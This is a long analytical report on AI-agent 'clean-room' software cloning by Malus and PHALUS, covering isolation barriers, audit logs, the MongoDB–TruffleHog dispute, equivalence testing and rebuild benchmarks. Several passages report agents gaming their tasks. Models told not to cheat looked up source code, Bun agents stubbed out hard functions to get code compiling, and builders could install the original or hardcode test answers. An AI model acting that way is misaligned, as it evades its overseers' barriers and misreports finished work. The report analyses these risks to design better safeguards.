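An analyst could discover the missing behaviours by running the original package on many inputs and recording the results, without reading the source. Columbia's engineers did something similar when they tested their BIOS against other companies' cards and programs. Neither of Ayrey and Nolan's accounts includes this step, and PHALUS takes its test scenarios from the documentation. Testing can also miss behaviours, since the analyst would have to think of trying a two-character padding or a length of 2.5. Reading the source code makes it much easier to see which inputs are worth trying.

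### Research on AI-written specifications

Two research projects published in 2025 measured how well language models write specifications in formal languages, which a computer can check. One gave the models source code, and the other gave them written descriptions.

In *SpecGen*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked a model to state formally what each of a set of Java programs requires and guarantees. A verifier then tried to prove that the code met the specification. If the proof failed, the system returned the error messages to the model for another attempt, and later tried small changes to the specification itself. It produced provable specifications for 279 of 385 programs (72 per cent). Even a vague specification can pass, because the proof only shows that it is true of the code. For example, "returns a string" is true of left-pad but would be useless to a builder.

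*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test. Models had to turn ordinary English descriptions of 189 programming tasks into formal specifications. A specification counted as successful only if it accepted correct results and rejected incorrect ones. The best model tested succeeded on about half of the tasks at the first attempt.

Both projects used models that are now well out of date, and current ones would probably score much higher. Their tasks involved short, self-contained programs and formal notation, while Malus's analyst agent writes mostly in prose about packages that may have hundreds of functions. *VERINA*'s descriptions were also written for the project and contained what the model needed, which a README often doesn't.

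An analyst that reads the source code should benefit most from better models, because the code contains all the information it needs. A better model can also make better use of documentation alone, but left-pad's 2016 README doesn't cover two-character padding. If an analyst that read only the README specified "xyxya", it would have either guessed correctly or remembered the code from its training data.

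## Writing the code behind a barrier

Once the specification is finished, the builder agent has to write a package from it without learning anything else about the original. The barrier must keep out the original source code, and should also keep out anything else that reveals how the author wrote the program, such as comments, internal file names or tests of private functions. The builder may see the specification, including the names of the public functions and the results they return. PHALUS also withholds the original documentation, so the builder learns what was in the README only through the analyst's description.

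### From a fresh chat to separate agents

In his FOSDEM demonstration, Ayrey created the barrier simply by opening a new ChatGPT conversation and pasting in the left-pad specification. ChatGPT wrote the library, and he told the audience that they now had a clean-room left-pad.

A new conversation works as a barrier because a language model does not by itself remember earlier ones. Apart from its training, the model can draw only on its context, the text that the software sends it with each request. The first conversation's context included left-pad's source code, while the second had only the specification.

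But ChatGPT can get around this. With memory switched on, it can bring details from past chats into a new one. It can also search the web, where left-pad's ten lines are easy to find. Ayrey mentioned neither feature. He had also read the code himself, and could have added a hint to the prompt without anyone noticing. This doesn't matter much in a demonstration, but a company defending a clone in court would want better evidence than the word of the person who did the pasting.

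On the Malus website, the makers promise a stricter arrangement in which separate agents do the two jobs and never communicate. No person has to carry the specification across, so there is less opportunity for hints. But while Phoenix's programmer could ask about gaps in the BIOS specification, a Malus builder has to guess. If the left-pad specification doesn't cover a two-character padding string, the clone will return "xyxya" or "xya" depending on how the builder writes the function.

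A barrier can prevent the builder from opening the original, but the analyst can still put some of the original into the specification. Nolan therefore overstated the case when he told the FOSDEM audience that the separation at Phoenix made copying "physically impossible".

Customers cannot confirm that the agents were separate, but they could search the specification documents they receive for pieces of the original code. Finding none would suggest that the documents are clean, but the builder might also have received other material.

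### Contexts, processes and containers

PHALUS offers three levels of isolation, and the user chooses one in a settings file. Its README lists the levels but doesn't describe them in detail, so the table shows what each kind of separation usually provides.

| Setting | What separates the builder | What this rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context (the default) | A separate conversation with the model | The builder's model seeing text left over from the analysis | Reaching the original through shared memory, files or the network, if the builder has tools for it |
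| Process | A separate running program with its own memory | Text passing by accident through the analyst's memory, for example because of a bug | Opening files on the same computer, or going online |
| Container, with no network | A closed environment with its own files | Opening files that nobody has shared with the container, or downloading anything from inside it | Learning from the specification or from the model's training |

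The default is much like Ayrey's demonstration, with a program doing the copying and pasting. That may be enough for a builder that can only return text, since it cannot open a file or a web page. A builder that can run commands is riskier. It could search the disk for a copy of left-pad that another project had installed, and a JavaScript developer's computer often holds several. It could also install left-pad from npm and deliver a "clone" that calls the original.

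The container settings prevent this by turning off the network. They also limit the container to 256 MB of memory, one processor, 64 processes and 60 seconds, which mainly helps stop code that runs out of control.

These settings suggest that the language model runs outside the container. A capable model needs far more than 256 MB, and a container with no network could not reach Anthropic, the default provider. PHALUS also allows 600 seconds for a request to the model, ten times the container's limit. The container therefore probably holds only the new code and the commands that run on it. Some commercial providers can search the web on their own servers when a request enables that feature. A container on the user's computer would not prevent this, so the software that makes the request has to leave the feature off.

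PHALUS also works with Ollama, a program that runs models on the user's own computer, so a cautious user could finish the analysis, disconnect the computer from the internet and then start the builder. But models small enough for an ordinary computer generally write worse code than the best commercial ones.

### Checksums and the audit log

PHALUS logs the specification with SHA-256 checksums as it crosses the barrier. SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number. Changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same number. Anyone who later receives the ten documents can calculate their checksums and compare them with the log. If the checksums match, the documents are the same ones that PHALUS logged at the barrier.

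The software adds an entry to the log for each step and does not change earlier entries. By default, it saves the log and the specification with the clone, and a user can display either with a single command.

The log is useful for finding mistakes, but a court would have reason to be careful with it because it is on a computer that the user controls. The user could edit the file and calculate new checksums, or delete an embarrassing run and keep only the next one. A company that expected a dispute could reduce this risk by sending each log to a lawyer or a timestamping service as soon as the run ended. An outsider would then know that the company had not changed the log since that date.

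Even a genuine log records only what passed through the barrier, and the builder may have had other sources. A checksum also doesn't show whether a document should have crossed. If the analyst had described left-pad's loop step by step, PHALUS would have logged that description in the same way as a harmless one.

### The builder loop

The builder in PHALUS works in a loop of four steps called observe, reason, gate and act. The loop comes from Symbiont, a framework for running AI agents. According to the README, the builder writes files, checks that the public interface is complete, fixes missing imports and repeats until the package is finished. For left-pad, the first pass could go like this:

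1. Observe: the model receives the specification and learns that it has not written any files yet.
2. Reason: the model decides what to do next and proposes an action, such as creating a file called index.js with a function that takes three arguments.
3. Gate: the software checks the proposed action against its rules before anything happens. It might, for example, refuse to write a file outside the output folder.
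4. Act: the software creates the file and includes the result in the next observation.

Suppose index.js imports a helper function from repeat.js, a file that does not exist yet. A check finds the broken import, and on the next pass the model either writes repeat.js or puts the helper in index.js. Once the package has its one public function and all its imports work, the builder can stop. The software then checks the syntax, runs tests and compares the clone with the original.

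The gate matters to the barrier as well as to code quality. A developer can tell a model not to look up the original, but the model may look it up anyway. If the gate permits only writing files and running a few fixed checks, the model can't look anything up. A gate that permits any command gives little protection, especially at the default isolation level.

The builder can check its work for completeness only against the specification. If the analyst leaves one of Lodash's functions out of the specification, the builder can finish without writing it and still pass the check. Code can also have a complete interface but behave wrongly. For example, a left-pad that returned every text unchanged would still have the right function with the right three arguments.

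In version 0.7.0 of PHALUS, the builder's default output limit is 65,536 tokens, four times the analyst's. For Lodash, that is about 218 tokens per function, and the builder can write more on later passes. With a large package, the builder is therefore more likely to lack information than room to write.

PHALUS can also build the clone in a different programming language. A Rust version of left-pad could not contain the JavaScript lines word for word, but it could still follow the same steps in the same order. It also could not directly replace left-pad in a JavaScript program, so this option mainly suits someone who wants the function for a Rust project.

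### What can still get through

Leaks through the specification are the hardest to prevent, because the specification has to cross the barrier. Software can find and reject blocks of code in it, but would miss a plain-English description of left-pad's loop. Somebody therefore has to read the specification, as a lawyer does in a traditional clean room. For a 50-package order, that would mean reading 500 documents, which would eliminate much of the saving from using AI.

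The metadata document also gives the builder the original package's name and version, which it does not need to write the code. A builder with web access could use them to search for the original. The name can also prompt a model to recall code from its training, and no barrier can remove that training. Leaving the name out would help only slightly with left-pad, because the public function has almost the same name.

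A person can pass hints across the barrier without meaning to. Suppose a user compares the first clone with the original, notices a difference, adds a sentence to the specification and runs the builder again. After ten rounds, the specification might contain much of the original's design, even though the builder had never seen the source and no run's log showed a breach of the barrier. To detect this, an outsider would need all ten versions of the specification and some idea of where the changes came from.

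By default, PHALUS uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both sides of the barrier, so the two agents have separate contexts but the same training. A user can roughly imitate Phoenix's choice of a TMS9900 programmer by using another company's model as the builder. This probably helps only modestly with a package as well known as left-pad, which is likely to be in both models' training data.

### MongoDB and the TruffleHog rules

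The case that led to the FOSDEM talk involved no barrier, if Ayrey's account is right. It concerns TruffleHog, the tool for finding passwords and keys in code. Ayrey created it in 2016 to help earn bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of security flaws. He is also the co-founder and chief executive of Truffle Security, according to Expa (2023), an investor in the company. He therefore knows TruffleHog's code well and has a financial interest in how competitors use it.

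A scanner like TruffleHog depends on its detection rules, each of which describes one kind of secret. For example, one type of GitHub access token is "ghp_" followed by 36 letters and digits. A rule for it contains a pattern that matches this format, and often a way to check with GitHub whether the token still works. A scanner with more rules can recognise more kinds of secrets, so a large collection of rules is a valuable part of the product.

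According to Ayrey and Nolan, MongoDB used Cursor to recreate copyleft code under the Apache licence and left the prompts in its repository. They said on stage that the company took about 700 TruffleHog rules and copied some of the original code, but they did not quote a prompt or identify a copied line.

The description fits Kingfisher, a secret scanner that MongoDB released under the Apache licence on 16 June 2025. MongoDB's *Introducing Kingfisher* (2025) gives a different history. A MongoDB security engineer began it as a pet project in July 2024 because existing scanners were slow and inflexible and raised too many false alarms. Kingfisher started from a copy of Nosey Parker, another Apache-licensed scanner. MongoDB advertised more than 700 "custom-built" rules. The post does not mention AI tools, and it mentions TruffleHog only as a competitor in a speed test that Kingfisher won.

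That post came out seven months before the talk, so it is not a reply to the accusation. MongoDB does not appear to have replied publicly.

The figure 700 appears in both accounts, and Ayrey and Nolan may have taken it from MongoDB's total. If so, their claim is probably too broad, because Nosey Parker had its own rules and Kingfisher presumably kept some of them. MongoDB could still have taken hundreds of rules from TruffleHog.

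MongoDB's changelog for Kingfisher adds some circumstantial evidence. Soon after the release, version 1.13 added "new rules" for 29 services, including Stripe, PayPal and npm. It is a little strange that a scanner with more than 700 rules had none for such common services. Version 1.15 then included a "rule cleanup". By spring 2026, a copy of the project's README on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed 601 rules, around 100 fewer than at launch despite the additions.

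The number of rules may have fallen because MongoDB removed those that came from TruffleHog and rewrote some of them. But it could also have merged duplicates, dropped rules that raised false alarms, or changed how it counted rules. The changelog entries from version 1.9 to 1.44 don't explain the drop or mention TruffleHog, so the drop is weak evidence of copying.

MongoDB was careless about crediting at least one project, Nosey Parker. It updated the README to give "proper attribution" in version 1.17 and added a notice file in version 1.18. But the launch post had already named Nosey Parker, so the company was not hiding the connection, and incomplete credit to one project is not evidence of copying from another.

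The claim about AI tools also has some support. In spring 2026, Ecosyste.ms listed an AGENTS.md file in the repository. Developers use these files to instruct AI coding agents, so Kingfisher's developers had probably used such agents by then. The listing does not show what they had asked an agent to do in 2025.

The prompts would be much better evidence. If one told Cursor to convert TruffleHog's rules into Kingfisher's format, the same agent read the original and wrote the replacement, with no barrier between the two steps. Comparing the rules themselves would need more care, because two programmers working independently could write the same pattern for a GitHub token, whose format GitHub chose. An identical comment, or the same mistake in a rule for an obscure service, would be far more convincing.

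With a barrier, an analyst agent could have listed the format of each kind of key and the address used to check it, and a builder agent could have written the rules from that list. For many services, the analyst could have found these facts in the service's own documentation instead of in TruffleHog. Undocumented formats would have been harder to list without TruffleHog, because someone had to work them out from real examples.

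In version 2.0, released around August 2026, MongoDB replaced Kingfisher's original rules with rules from Betterleaks, another secret scanner, and filled the gaps with some from a project called Veles. According to the release notes, this gives developers a shared format and lets Kingfisher's team concentrate on scanning speed and other features. Anyone checking Ayrey's accusation therefore has to examine the older releases. Ecosyste.ms counted 69 forks (copies of the repository under other accounts) in spring 2026, and any not updated since then still contain the old rules.

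## Testing whether the clone does the same job

A clone can be free of the original's code and still break the program that uses it. The developers of PHALUS describe its output as "functionally equivalent code". Taken strictly, this means that for every input x,

clone(x) = original(x)

where the result includes everything that the calling program or its users could notice.

The clone needs the same interface, so that a program can load it the same way and call the same functions with arguments in the same order. It has to return the same values and fail on the same inputs, sometimes with the same error message. Speed matters too. Lodash's `uniq` function, for example, removes duplicates from a list. For lists of 200 items or more, it switches to a faster way of checking for duplicates, which the manual doesn't mention. A clone that compared each item with all the earlier ones would return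 the same list, but it would need about 5 billion comparisons for 100,000 different items.

Undocumented behaviour is the hardest to match. Once a package has enough users, some of them come to depend on almost anything it does, including its bugs. Programmers call this Hyrum's law, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright. A Slashdot commenter applied the same reasoning to AI clones. Documentation is enough to match a program's features, the commenter wrote, but a drop-in replacement also has to match the bugs and edge cases, and finding those requires access to the program itself.

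Most customers do not need the clone to match the original in every way. A company that calls five of Lodash's 300 or so functions can ignore faults in the rest. But customers do not show Malus their code, so Malus cannot know which functions they use.

### From syntax checks to security scans

A careful developer would test a clone in stages, starting with the checks that take the least effort. The last column of the table shows which of these checks appear in PHALUS's README or design draft.

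| Check | Example of a fault it catches | In PHALUS? |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | A missing bracket | Yes |
| Public functions | A Lodash clone without `uniq` | Yes, against the specification |
| Unit tests | A left-pad that shortens long text | Yes, with tests based on the documentation |
| Running both programs on the same inputs | Any difference in the results | Not listed |
| Performance tests | A `uniq` that takes minutes on a long list | Not listed |
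| Security scan | A function that runs a user's text as code | Not listed |

PHALUS checks the clone's code against the original's for signs of copying, but it doesn't compare what the two programs do.

Malus has published no test results for its clones, and it is unclear which of these checks it runs. 404 Media's statement that the site does exactly what it advertises is too general to settle the matter. The FOSDEM demonstration by Ayrey and Nolan had no testing step.

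In PHALUS, the analyst agent writes test scenarios from the documentation, and the builder agent turns them into unit tests and writes the code. If the analyst misunderstands the documentation, the code and the tests will contain the same mistake, and the clone will pass. For example, if PHALUS lost a space from a left-pad example while converting a web page to text, the builder could write a function that adds one space too few and a test that accepts the wrong result.

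*Rebuild Dossier* (2026), a paper about a tool that writes specifications for rebuilding apps, warns that an agent's report of passing tests needs to be verified. The tool uses mutation testing, which makes small deliberate changes to the code, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and runs the tests again. If the tests still pass, they were not testing that part of the program. This finds weak tests, but it doesn't show whether a test expects the right answer.

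PHALUS's design draft includes a sample session in which the software rebuilds Lodash in 847 lines, fewer than three per function. The developers probably made up the session as an illustration, but the only validation result on the screen is a similarity score, so a customer couldn't tell from that screen alone whether the functions work.

### Running the original and the clone side by side

A more convincing method is differential testing, in which a tester gives both programs the same inputs and looks for differences. It doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the documentation, because the original supplies the right answers. For a JavaScript package, it could work as follows:

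1. Collect a large number of calls, including odd ones with missing arguments, empty text or very long lists.
2. Run each call on the original and on the clone, in separate copies of the same environment.
3. Compare the returned values, the errors, and any changes to files or to the objects that the caller passed in.
4. Ignore differences that have no meaning, such as the current time in a log message.
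5. Investigate the rest, and decide whether each one matters to the customer.

Trail of Bits' *Introducing DIFFER, a new tool for testing and validating transformed programs* (2024) presents an open-source tool for checking whether a program still does the same job after other software has altered it, for instance by translating it from C to Rust.

Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. Suppose a tester draws n calls at random and finds no differences. If the true share of differing calls is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives a useful rule of thumb:

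p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 matching calls, the tester can be about 95 per cent confident that the two programs differ on no more than one call in a thousand. If a busy website calls the function a million times a day, the clone could still return a different result from the original a thousand times a day.

The rule also holds only if the test calls resemble the real ones. The customer is best placed to ensure this, because it can record the calls its own program makes to Lodash and replay them on the clone. It can also swap in the clone and run its application's existing tests, and it needs no help from Malus for either step.

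Differential testing fits well with a clean room because its reports can describe what the original does without revealing its code. For example, a report that a certain input should return "xyxya" describes only left-pad's behavior. If software writes these reports, the risk is also lower that a person who has read the original will include a hint about how it works.

### Using the original project's tests

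PHALUS keeps the original project's tests from its analyst, although many open-source projects have hundreds of them and they seem an obvious way to check a clone. There is some reason for this. Tests often call private functions, and their comments may explain an algorithm. Even the choice of test data can reveal how the original works. For example, a test of `uniq` on a list of exactly 200 items would suggest that the original does something different at that length. The tests are also copyrighted code under the project's licence, and the builder could copy from them if it saw them.

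But a separate tester could run the test suite on the finished clone without showing it to the builder, and report only which inputs gave the wrong results. The GPL lets people run unmodified software without conditions, so a private test run should not create a duty to publish the clone. The tester should keep a record of every report, to show that the builder received only facts about behaviour.

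The tests load parts of the package by name, so the builder would need to know those names in advance. In *The Code of Theseus* (2026), an experiment in which agents rebuilt 29 libraries from recovered design documents, the builder received a list of the modules, classes and functions that the tests import. Without this list, the tests would have failed before checking anything. The builder could also see and run 30 per cent of the tests. A clean-room team could safely give the builder the public names, but showing it some of the original tests would weaken the team's claim that the builder worked only from a specification.

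Hiding the tests also makes the results more reliable, because an agent that can see every test could write a table of the expected answers instead of a working program. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for clean-room tasks, in which the agent gets a public specification and three worked examples, may not install the listed existing implementations, and never sees the programs that grade its work.

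### How well models rebuild whole programs

No benchmark tests Malus itself, but several measure related tasks. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to rebuild command-line programs from their documentation and a copy they can run but not read. MirrorCode, which the research group Epoch AI developed with the evaluation organisation METR, sets a similar task. Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) tests rewriting programs in another language with the source code available. *SWE-Recreation* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents only the screen of a running website or phone app, which they can click and type into.

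| Benchmark | Targets | Measure of success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench, May 2026 | 200 programs | Programs that pass every hidden test | 0% in the paper |
| MirrorCode, mid-2026 | 25 programs | Programs that match the original's output on every test | 56%, Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Code Migration, October 2026 | 40 programs | Average share of hidden tests passed | 69.8%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
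| SWE-Recreation, November 2026 | 54 websites and apps | Average credit for required tasks, from 0 to 1 | 0.530 |

The MirrorCode score comes from The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Models have improved quickly. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes an estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30 per cent and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

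Opus 4.7 was also tested on ProgramBench, where it solved nothing completely and passed at least 95 per cent of the tests on only 3 per cent of the programs. Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of programs, since ProgramBench includes very large ones such as the video tool FFmpeg. The agents could also check their work against about two thirds of the tests in MirrorCode, but saw none in ProgramBench. Their budgets were also far larger in MirrorCode. An average ProgramBench attempt by Opus 4.7 cost $3.81, whereas its MirrorCode rebuild of gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, took 14 hours and cost $251, according to Epoch AI. Within a week of the ProgramBench paper, GPT-5.5 solved one task, the first to be solved completely, as Lieret (2026) announced in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*.

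A builder agent at Malus has less to work with than the agents in either benchmark. It gets a specification but no original program to run, and its budget is small. At a cent per kilobyte, Malus would charge about $5.50 for code as long as gotree, if gotree's lines average 35 characters.

Having the source code does not guarantee a perfect copy either. In Vals AI's test, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to reproduce any of the 120 command-line migrations completely, and it reproduced six. Vals AI has since replaced this version of the benchmark, revising the tests and changing the agent software, so some of the failures may have come from the set-up. Several models passed about two thirds of the hidden tests on average, which gives a programmer a good start but is not enough for a drop-in replacement.

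SWE-Recreation is a harder test because the agent has to discover what the app does before rebuilding it. A judge model, GPT-6 Astra, tried each required task on the finished replica and gave full credit for complete success, half for partial success, a quarter for a placeholder and none for a broken feature. Xu and colleagues found that no system fully reproduced more than 22.9 per cent of the requirements. Agents did best at browsing and navigation and worst at automation and recurring events. They sometimes got mathematical relationships wrong even after exploring the relevant feature. These results matter most to people cloning commercial apps, who often have no source code or detailed manual.

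Most npm packages are much smaller than these targets. The median ProgramBench program has 8,635 lines of code, while left-pad had 11 when its maintainer deleted it in 2016. Current models can probably write a correct left-pad almost every time if the specification is complete. A large order is harder to get right, because one bad clone can break the customer's program. If each clone in an order of 50 independently has a 99 per cent chance of being good enough, the chance that they all are is about 61 per cent (0.99⁵⁰). At 95 per cent each, it falls to about 8 per cent.

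Any equivalence test also needs a check that the clone is a new program, because a package that secretly calls the original would pass. When Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access but told them not to cheat, a panel of AI judges flagged the three stronger models for cheating on 20 to 36 per cent of tasks, mostly for looking up source code. The judges often disagreed, so cutting off the internet while the agent works is safer than relying on them to detect cheating.

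### The "100% CVE-free" claim

Malus also promotes its clones as "100% CVE-free". A CVE is an entry in a public catalogue of known security flaws, and each entry names the affected product. A new clone has no entries because nobody has had time to find and report a flaw in it. The same is true of almost any new program, even an insecure one.

The clone could still mislead a company's security scanner. Many scanners look up each package's name and version in a database of known flaws. If the clone has a new name, these scanners will find no match and the warnings will disappear, even if the flaws remain.

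Some of the original's flaws are likely to reappear in the clone. In 2019, for example, Lodash's maintainers fixed a flaw in `defaultsDeep`, a function that fills in missing settings from a second object. The flaw let an attacker change the properties of every object in a program. The maintainers added a check inside the function, but the manual's description of the function doesn't mention it. A builder that worked only from that description could leave the check out, though a good model might add it anyway because this kind of flaw is well known in JavaScript.

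The Log4j flaw that Nolan mentioned at FOSDEM is a harder case because it came from a documented feature, which looked up certain expressions in the logged text. A faithful clone of the old version, written from its manual, might well have had the same flaw.

Recent measurements suggest that even strong models often write insecure code. Endor Labs' *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* reports that Claude Fable 5.1, working in the coding tool Claude Code, passed the functional tests on 87.2 per cent of tasks and the security tests on 37.4 per cent, both the highest scores on the company's leaderboard. The code therefore worked but failed the security tests on at least about half of the tasks. Endor Labs sells security software, so it has an interest in the problem, and security benchmarks usually pick tasks where mistakes are easy to make. The result is a good reason to scan each clone, though it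 doesn't mean that half of all clones are vulnerable.

A clone has some security advantages. The original maintainer can't sabotage it through an update, and an attack written for a bug in the original's code may fail against the clone. But popular packages have many users who look for flaws and report them, while a private clone has only its owner to find them.

### Upkeep after delivery

After delivery, the customer is responsible for fixing the clone's bugs and no longer receives the original project's fixes. Running the process again on each new release is cheap for small packages, but it may not bring in those fixes. For example, the 2019 repair to `defaultsDeep` required no change to the function's description, so an analyst that read only the documentation could write much the same specification as before. An analyst that read the source code would see the new check, but would still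 have to recognise why it mattered and describe it.

Rerunning the process also replaces far more code than an ordinary update. A maintainer might fix a bug by changing three lines, but the PHALUS design draft has the builder write the whole implementation again each time. The new clone could fix one fault and introduce others in functions that used to work. It would also lack any changes the customer had made to the old clone. The customer would have to repeat all the tests, which is manageable only if it has automated them.

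The alternative is to keep the clone and repair it, perhaps with another AI agent. On Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* leaderboard, which tests how well agents extend code in stages, GPT-6 Astra passed the core tests at about 69 per cent of the stages but met the strictest standard, which also covers edge cases and earlier features, at only about 16 per cent. AI-written clones may also be awkward for people to maintain. In ProgramBench, the models tended to put a whole program in one file and write longer functions than human programmers do.

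Whoever repairs the clone also has to respect the barrier. If an employee copies a fix from the original project, the clone will contain some of the code whose licence the company paid to avoid. Working from a written description of the flaw, such as a security advisory, is safer. The company has to keep following the original project's advisories and test its clone against each one, because nobody else will publish warnings about the clone.

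## Which projects were cloned, how fast and at what scale

Ayrey and Nolan have named ten works they say they cloned with AI. Five are packages that a company's software might depend on. The others are a video game, the firmware of two early personal computers, a book and the lyrics of a musical. The table gives the cloning times they stated at FOSDEM or on the Malus blog, and the evidence they offered.

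| Work | What it is | Stated time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| left-pad | JavaScript package | 10 seconds | Both ChatGPT steps on screen, no test |
| Selden's accounting book | Book from 1859 | About 10 minutes | On sale at Amazon, according to Ayrey |
| *Les Misérables* | Lyrics of a musical | None | A few lines performed on stage |
| Spacewar | Video game | 3 seconds (talk), 5 seconds (blog) | Game in play on screen |
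| Apple II firmware | Built-in software | About an hour (talk) | Commands running in an emulator |
| PC BIOS | The job Phoenix did | About an hour (blog) | Blog statement only |
| Log4j | Java package | None | Comic dialogue only |
| node-ipc | JavaScript package | None | Comic dialogue only |
| colors.js | JavaScript package | None | Comic dialogue only |
| faker.js | JavaScript package | None | Comic dialogue only |

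The makers do not appear to have published the code of any of these clones. Among the software clones, the evidence is strongest for Spacewar and the Apple II firmware, because the audience saw both in use. The left-pad demonstration showed the audience how the method works, but not whether the new function gives the right results.

The evidence for the last four packages in the table is much weaker. Nolan, playing the villain, described what had gone wrong with each package and then said he had cloned it and no longer had to worry. He was pitching a service in a scripted comedy, so some of these clones may never have existed.

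### Why the makers chose these works

Most of the examples illustrate a point in the talk's history of copyright. Left-pad is famous, and all its code fits on one slide. Ayrey and Nolan rewrote Selden's book to ask whether the Supreme Court would have ruled the same way if Baker had needed only ten minutes to write his version. They used *Les Misérables* because Victor Hugo objected to unauthorised Belgian editions of his books and campaigned for international copyright. The new lyrics came from Hugo's novel, which is out of copyright, so they are closer to a second adaptation of the book than to a clone of the musical.

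Ayrey used Spacewar to show that, because copyright is automatic, even a programmer who wants everyone to share a game has to attach a licence. He dated the game to the 1970s, but Steve Russell and others at MIT wrote it in 1962. Franklin Computer copied the Apple II firmware and lost in court. According to Ayrey, the company then spent almost four years on a messy clean-room version and ran out of money.

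Nolan picked Log4j for its security flaw, and node-ipc, colors.js and faker.js because their maintainers had sabotaged them. None of the five packages has a copyleft licence. For example, Log4j uses the Apache licence and colors.js uses the MIT licence. The examples therefore don't include the packages that companies have the most reason to replace, such as those under the AGPL.

They also vary widely in difficulty. Colors.js mainly adds colour codes to text, and a good model could probably write a replacement in one attempt. Faker.js makes up names, addresses and other test data in dozens of languages, so a clone needs a lot of data as well as code. Log4j is a big Java system. When outsiders tried the Malus site in March, it accepted only JavaScript manifests, so they could not have ordered a Log4j clone.

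### Seconds, minutes and an hour

The three-second time for Spacewar is hard to take literally. At the start of 2026, most commercial models produced between 50 and 200 tokens a second. A line of code takes roughly ten tokens, so three seconds would produce between 15 and 60 lines. A simple version with two ships, torpedoes and gravity usually needs a couple of hundred. A few providers had much faster hardware, but the makers did not mention using it. The five-second time on the blog is hard to take literally for the same reason, and neither time allows for an analyst agent to write a specification first.

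Ten seconds for left-pad is more believable. The function needs only 100 or 200 tokens, and a specification could fit into several hundred more.

Ayrey called the Spacewar clone "almost pixel accurate", but he did not show the two games side by side. Much of the original's feel comes from a star in the middle of the screen that pulls the ships towards it, so a clone could look right in a screenshot but handle differently. A fair test would run both games with the same key presses and compare where the ships end up.

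The AI rewrote Selden's book in a few seconds, and most of the ten minutes went on an argument about the cover. Amazon can take up to three days to review a self-published book, so the ten minutes presumably ended when the makers submitted it. The exercise shows how fast an AI can rewrite a book, but it carried no legal risk because Selden's copyright expired long ago and anyone may reprint his exact words.

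The most useful timing is the hour it took to clone the Apple II firmware, because Ayrey called it "by far the hardest thing" they had cloned and said he was surprised it worked at all. The firmware is small, between 8 and 12 kilobytes depending on the model. The makers ran their version in an emulator, a program that imitates the old computer's hardware, and it accepted commands.

However, many Apple II programs call firmware routines at fixed addresses, as PC programs did with the BIOS. Typing a few commands doesn't test whether the clone has those routines at the same addresses. Loading a dozen programs from the early 1980s would have been a better test.

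The Malus blog gives an hour as the time for a different job, cloning a BIOS as Phoenix did. The makers may have cloned both in about the same time. But Ayrey singled out the Apple II as the hardest, and neither he nor Nolan mentioned cloning a BIOS when they told the Phoenix story on stage, so the blog may have given the time for the wrong machine.

The website also compares the "4+ months" that Phoenix needed with "under 5 minutes" for Malus, but these times are for different work. Phoenix's engineers spent those months writing a BIOS that had to run other companies' software on real hardware. The five minutes is the machine's running time for a Malus order, which could be a few small JavaScript packages.

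If the blog is right about the BIOS, it is fairer to compare four months with an hour. One person works about 680 hours in four months, so the AI would have been about 700 times as fast, while the website's figures imply more than 8,000 times. Even 700 is probably too high, because Phoenix had a product it could sell, whereas the makers have reported no tests of their BIOS.

### Two large AI rewrites from 2026

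Two projects at the AI company Anthropic give a better idea of what a large rewrite involves. Both authors work there and used its models, so they had a reason to present the results favorably, but they also published the code and listed many of its faults.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes how agents wrote a new program that turns C code into processor instructions.

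| | Bun | C compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the new program | About 780,000 lines | 100,000 lines |
| Time | 11 days | Two weeks |
| Agents at once | Up to 64 | 16 |
| Cost of the models | About $165,000 | Just under $20,000 |
| Cost per line | About 21 cents | About 20 cents |
| Model output per line | About 900 tokens | About 1,400 tokens |
| Help from existing software | The original source code and tests | Existing test suites, and another compiler to compare with |
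| Known defects | 19 new bugs, all fixed | Slow results, some missing parts |

The Bun project was a translation and not a clean-room rewrite. The agents read all 535,496 lines of the original and followed its structure as closely as they could. It went through these stages:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with the model how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and the model wrote the results up as a guide.
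2. The agents tried the guide on three files.
3. They translated all 1,448 files. For each agent that wrote code, two others looked for mistakes in it.
4. They fixed about 16,000 errors that stopped the new code from compiling.
5. They fixed failing tests until the whole suite passed on six platforms.

By four in the afternoon on the first day of commits, the agents had added more than 750,000 lines, according to the project's log. "Absolutely none of it worked yet," Sumner wrote of this stage. The agents needed most of the next ten days to make it work, so a stated cloning time is clearer if it specifies whether it ends when the model stops writing or when the program passes its tests.

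Sumner wrote little of the code but watched the agents for most of the project and changed their instructions when they went wrong. Early on, some agents undid each other's work. When he asked them to get everything to compile, they replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins. He also had an unusually thorough set of tests, with nearly 1.4 million checks on Linux.

Even so, 19 new bugs got through. In one, a placeholder number lowered the limit on file names Bun could track from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects reached it. The new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the rewrite by hand.

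The compiler is closer to what Malus promises, because the agents wrote a new program without internet access. It can build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor and passes 99 per cent of the tests in most compiler test suites. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* quotes a review by Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM. Lattner found the agents' compiler more like "a competent textbook implementation" than an experimental research compiler.

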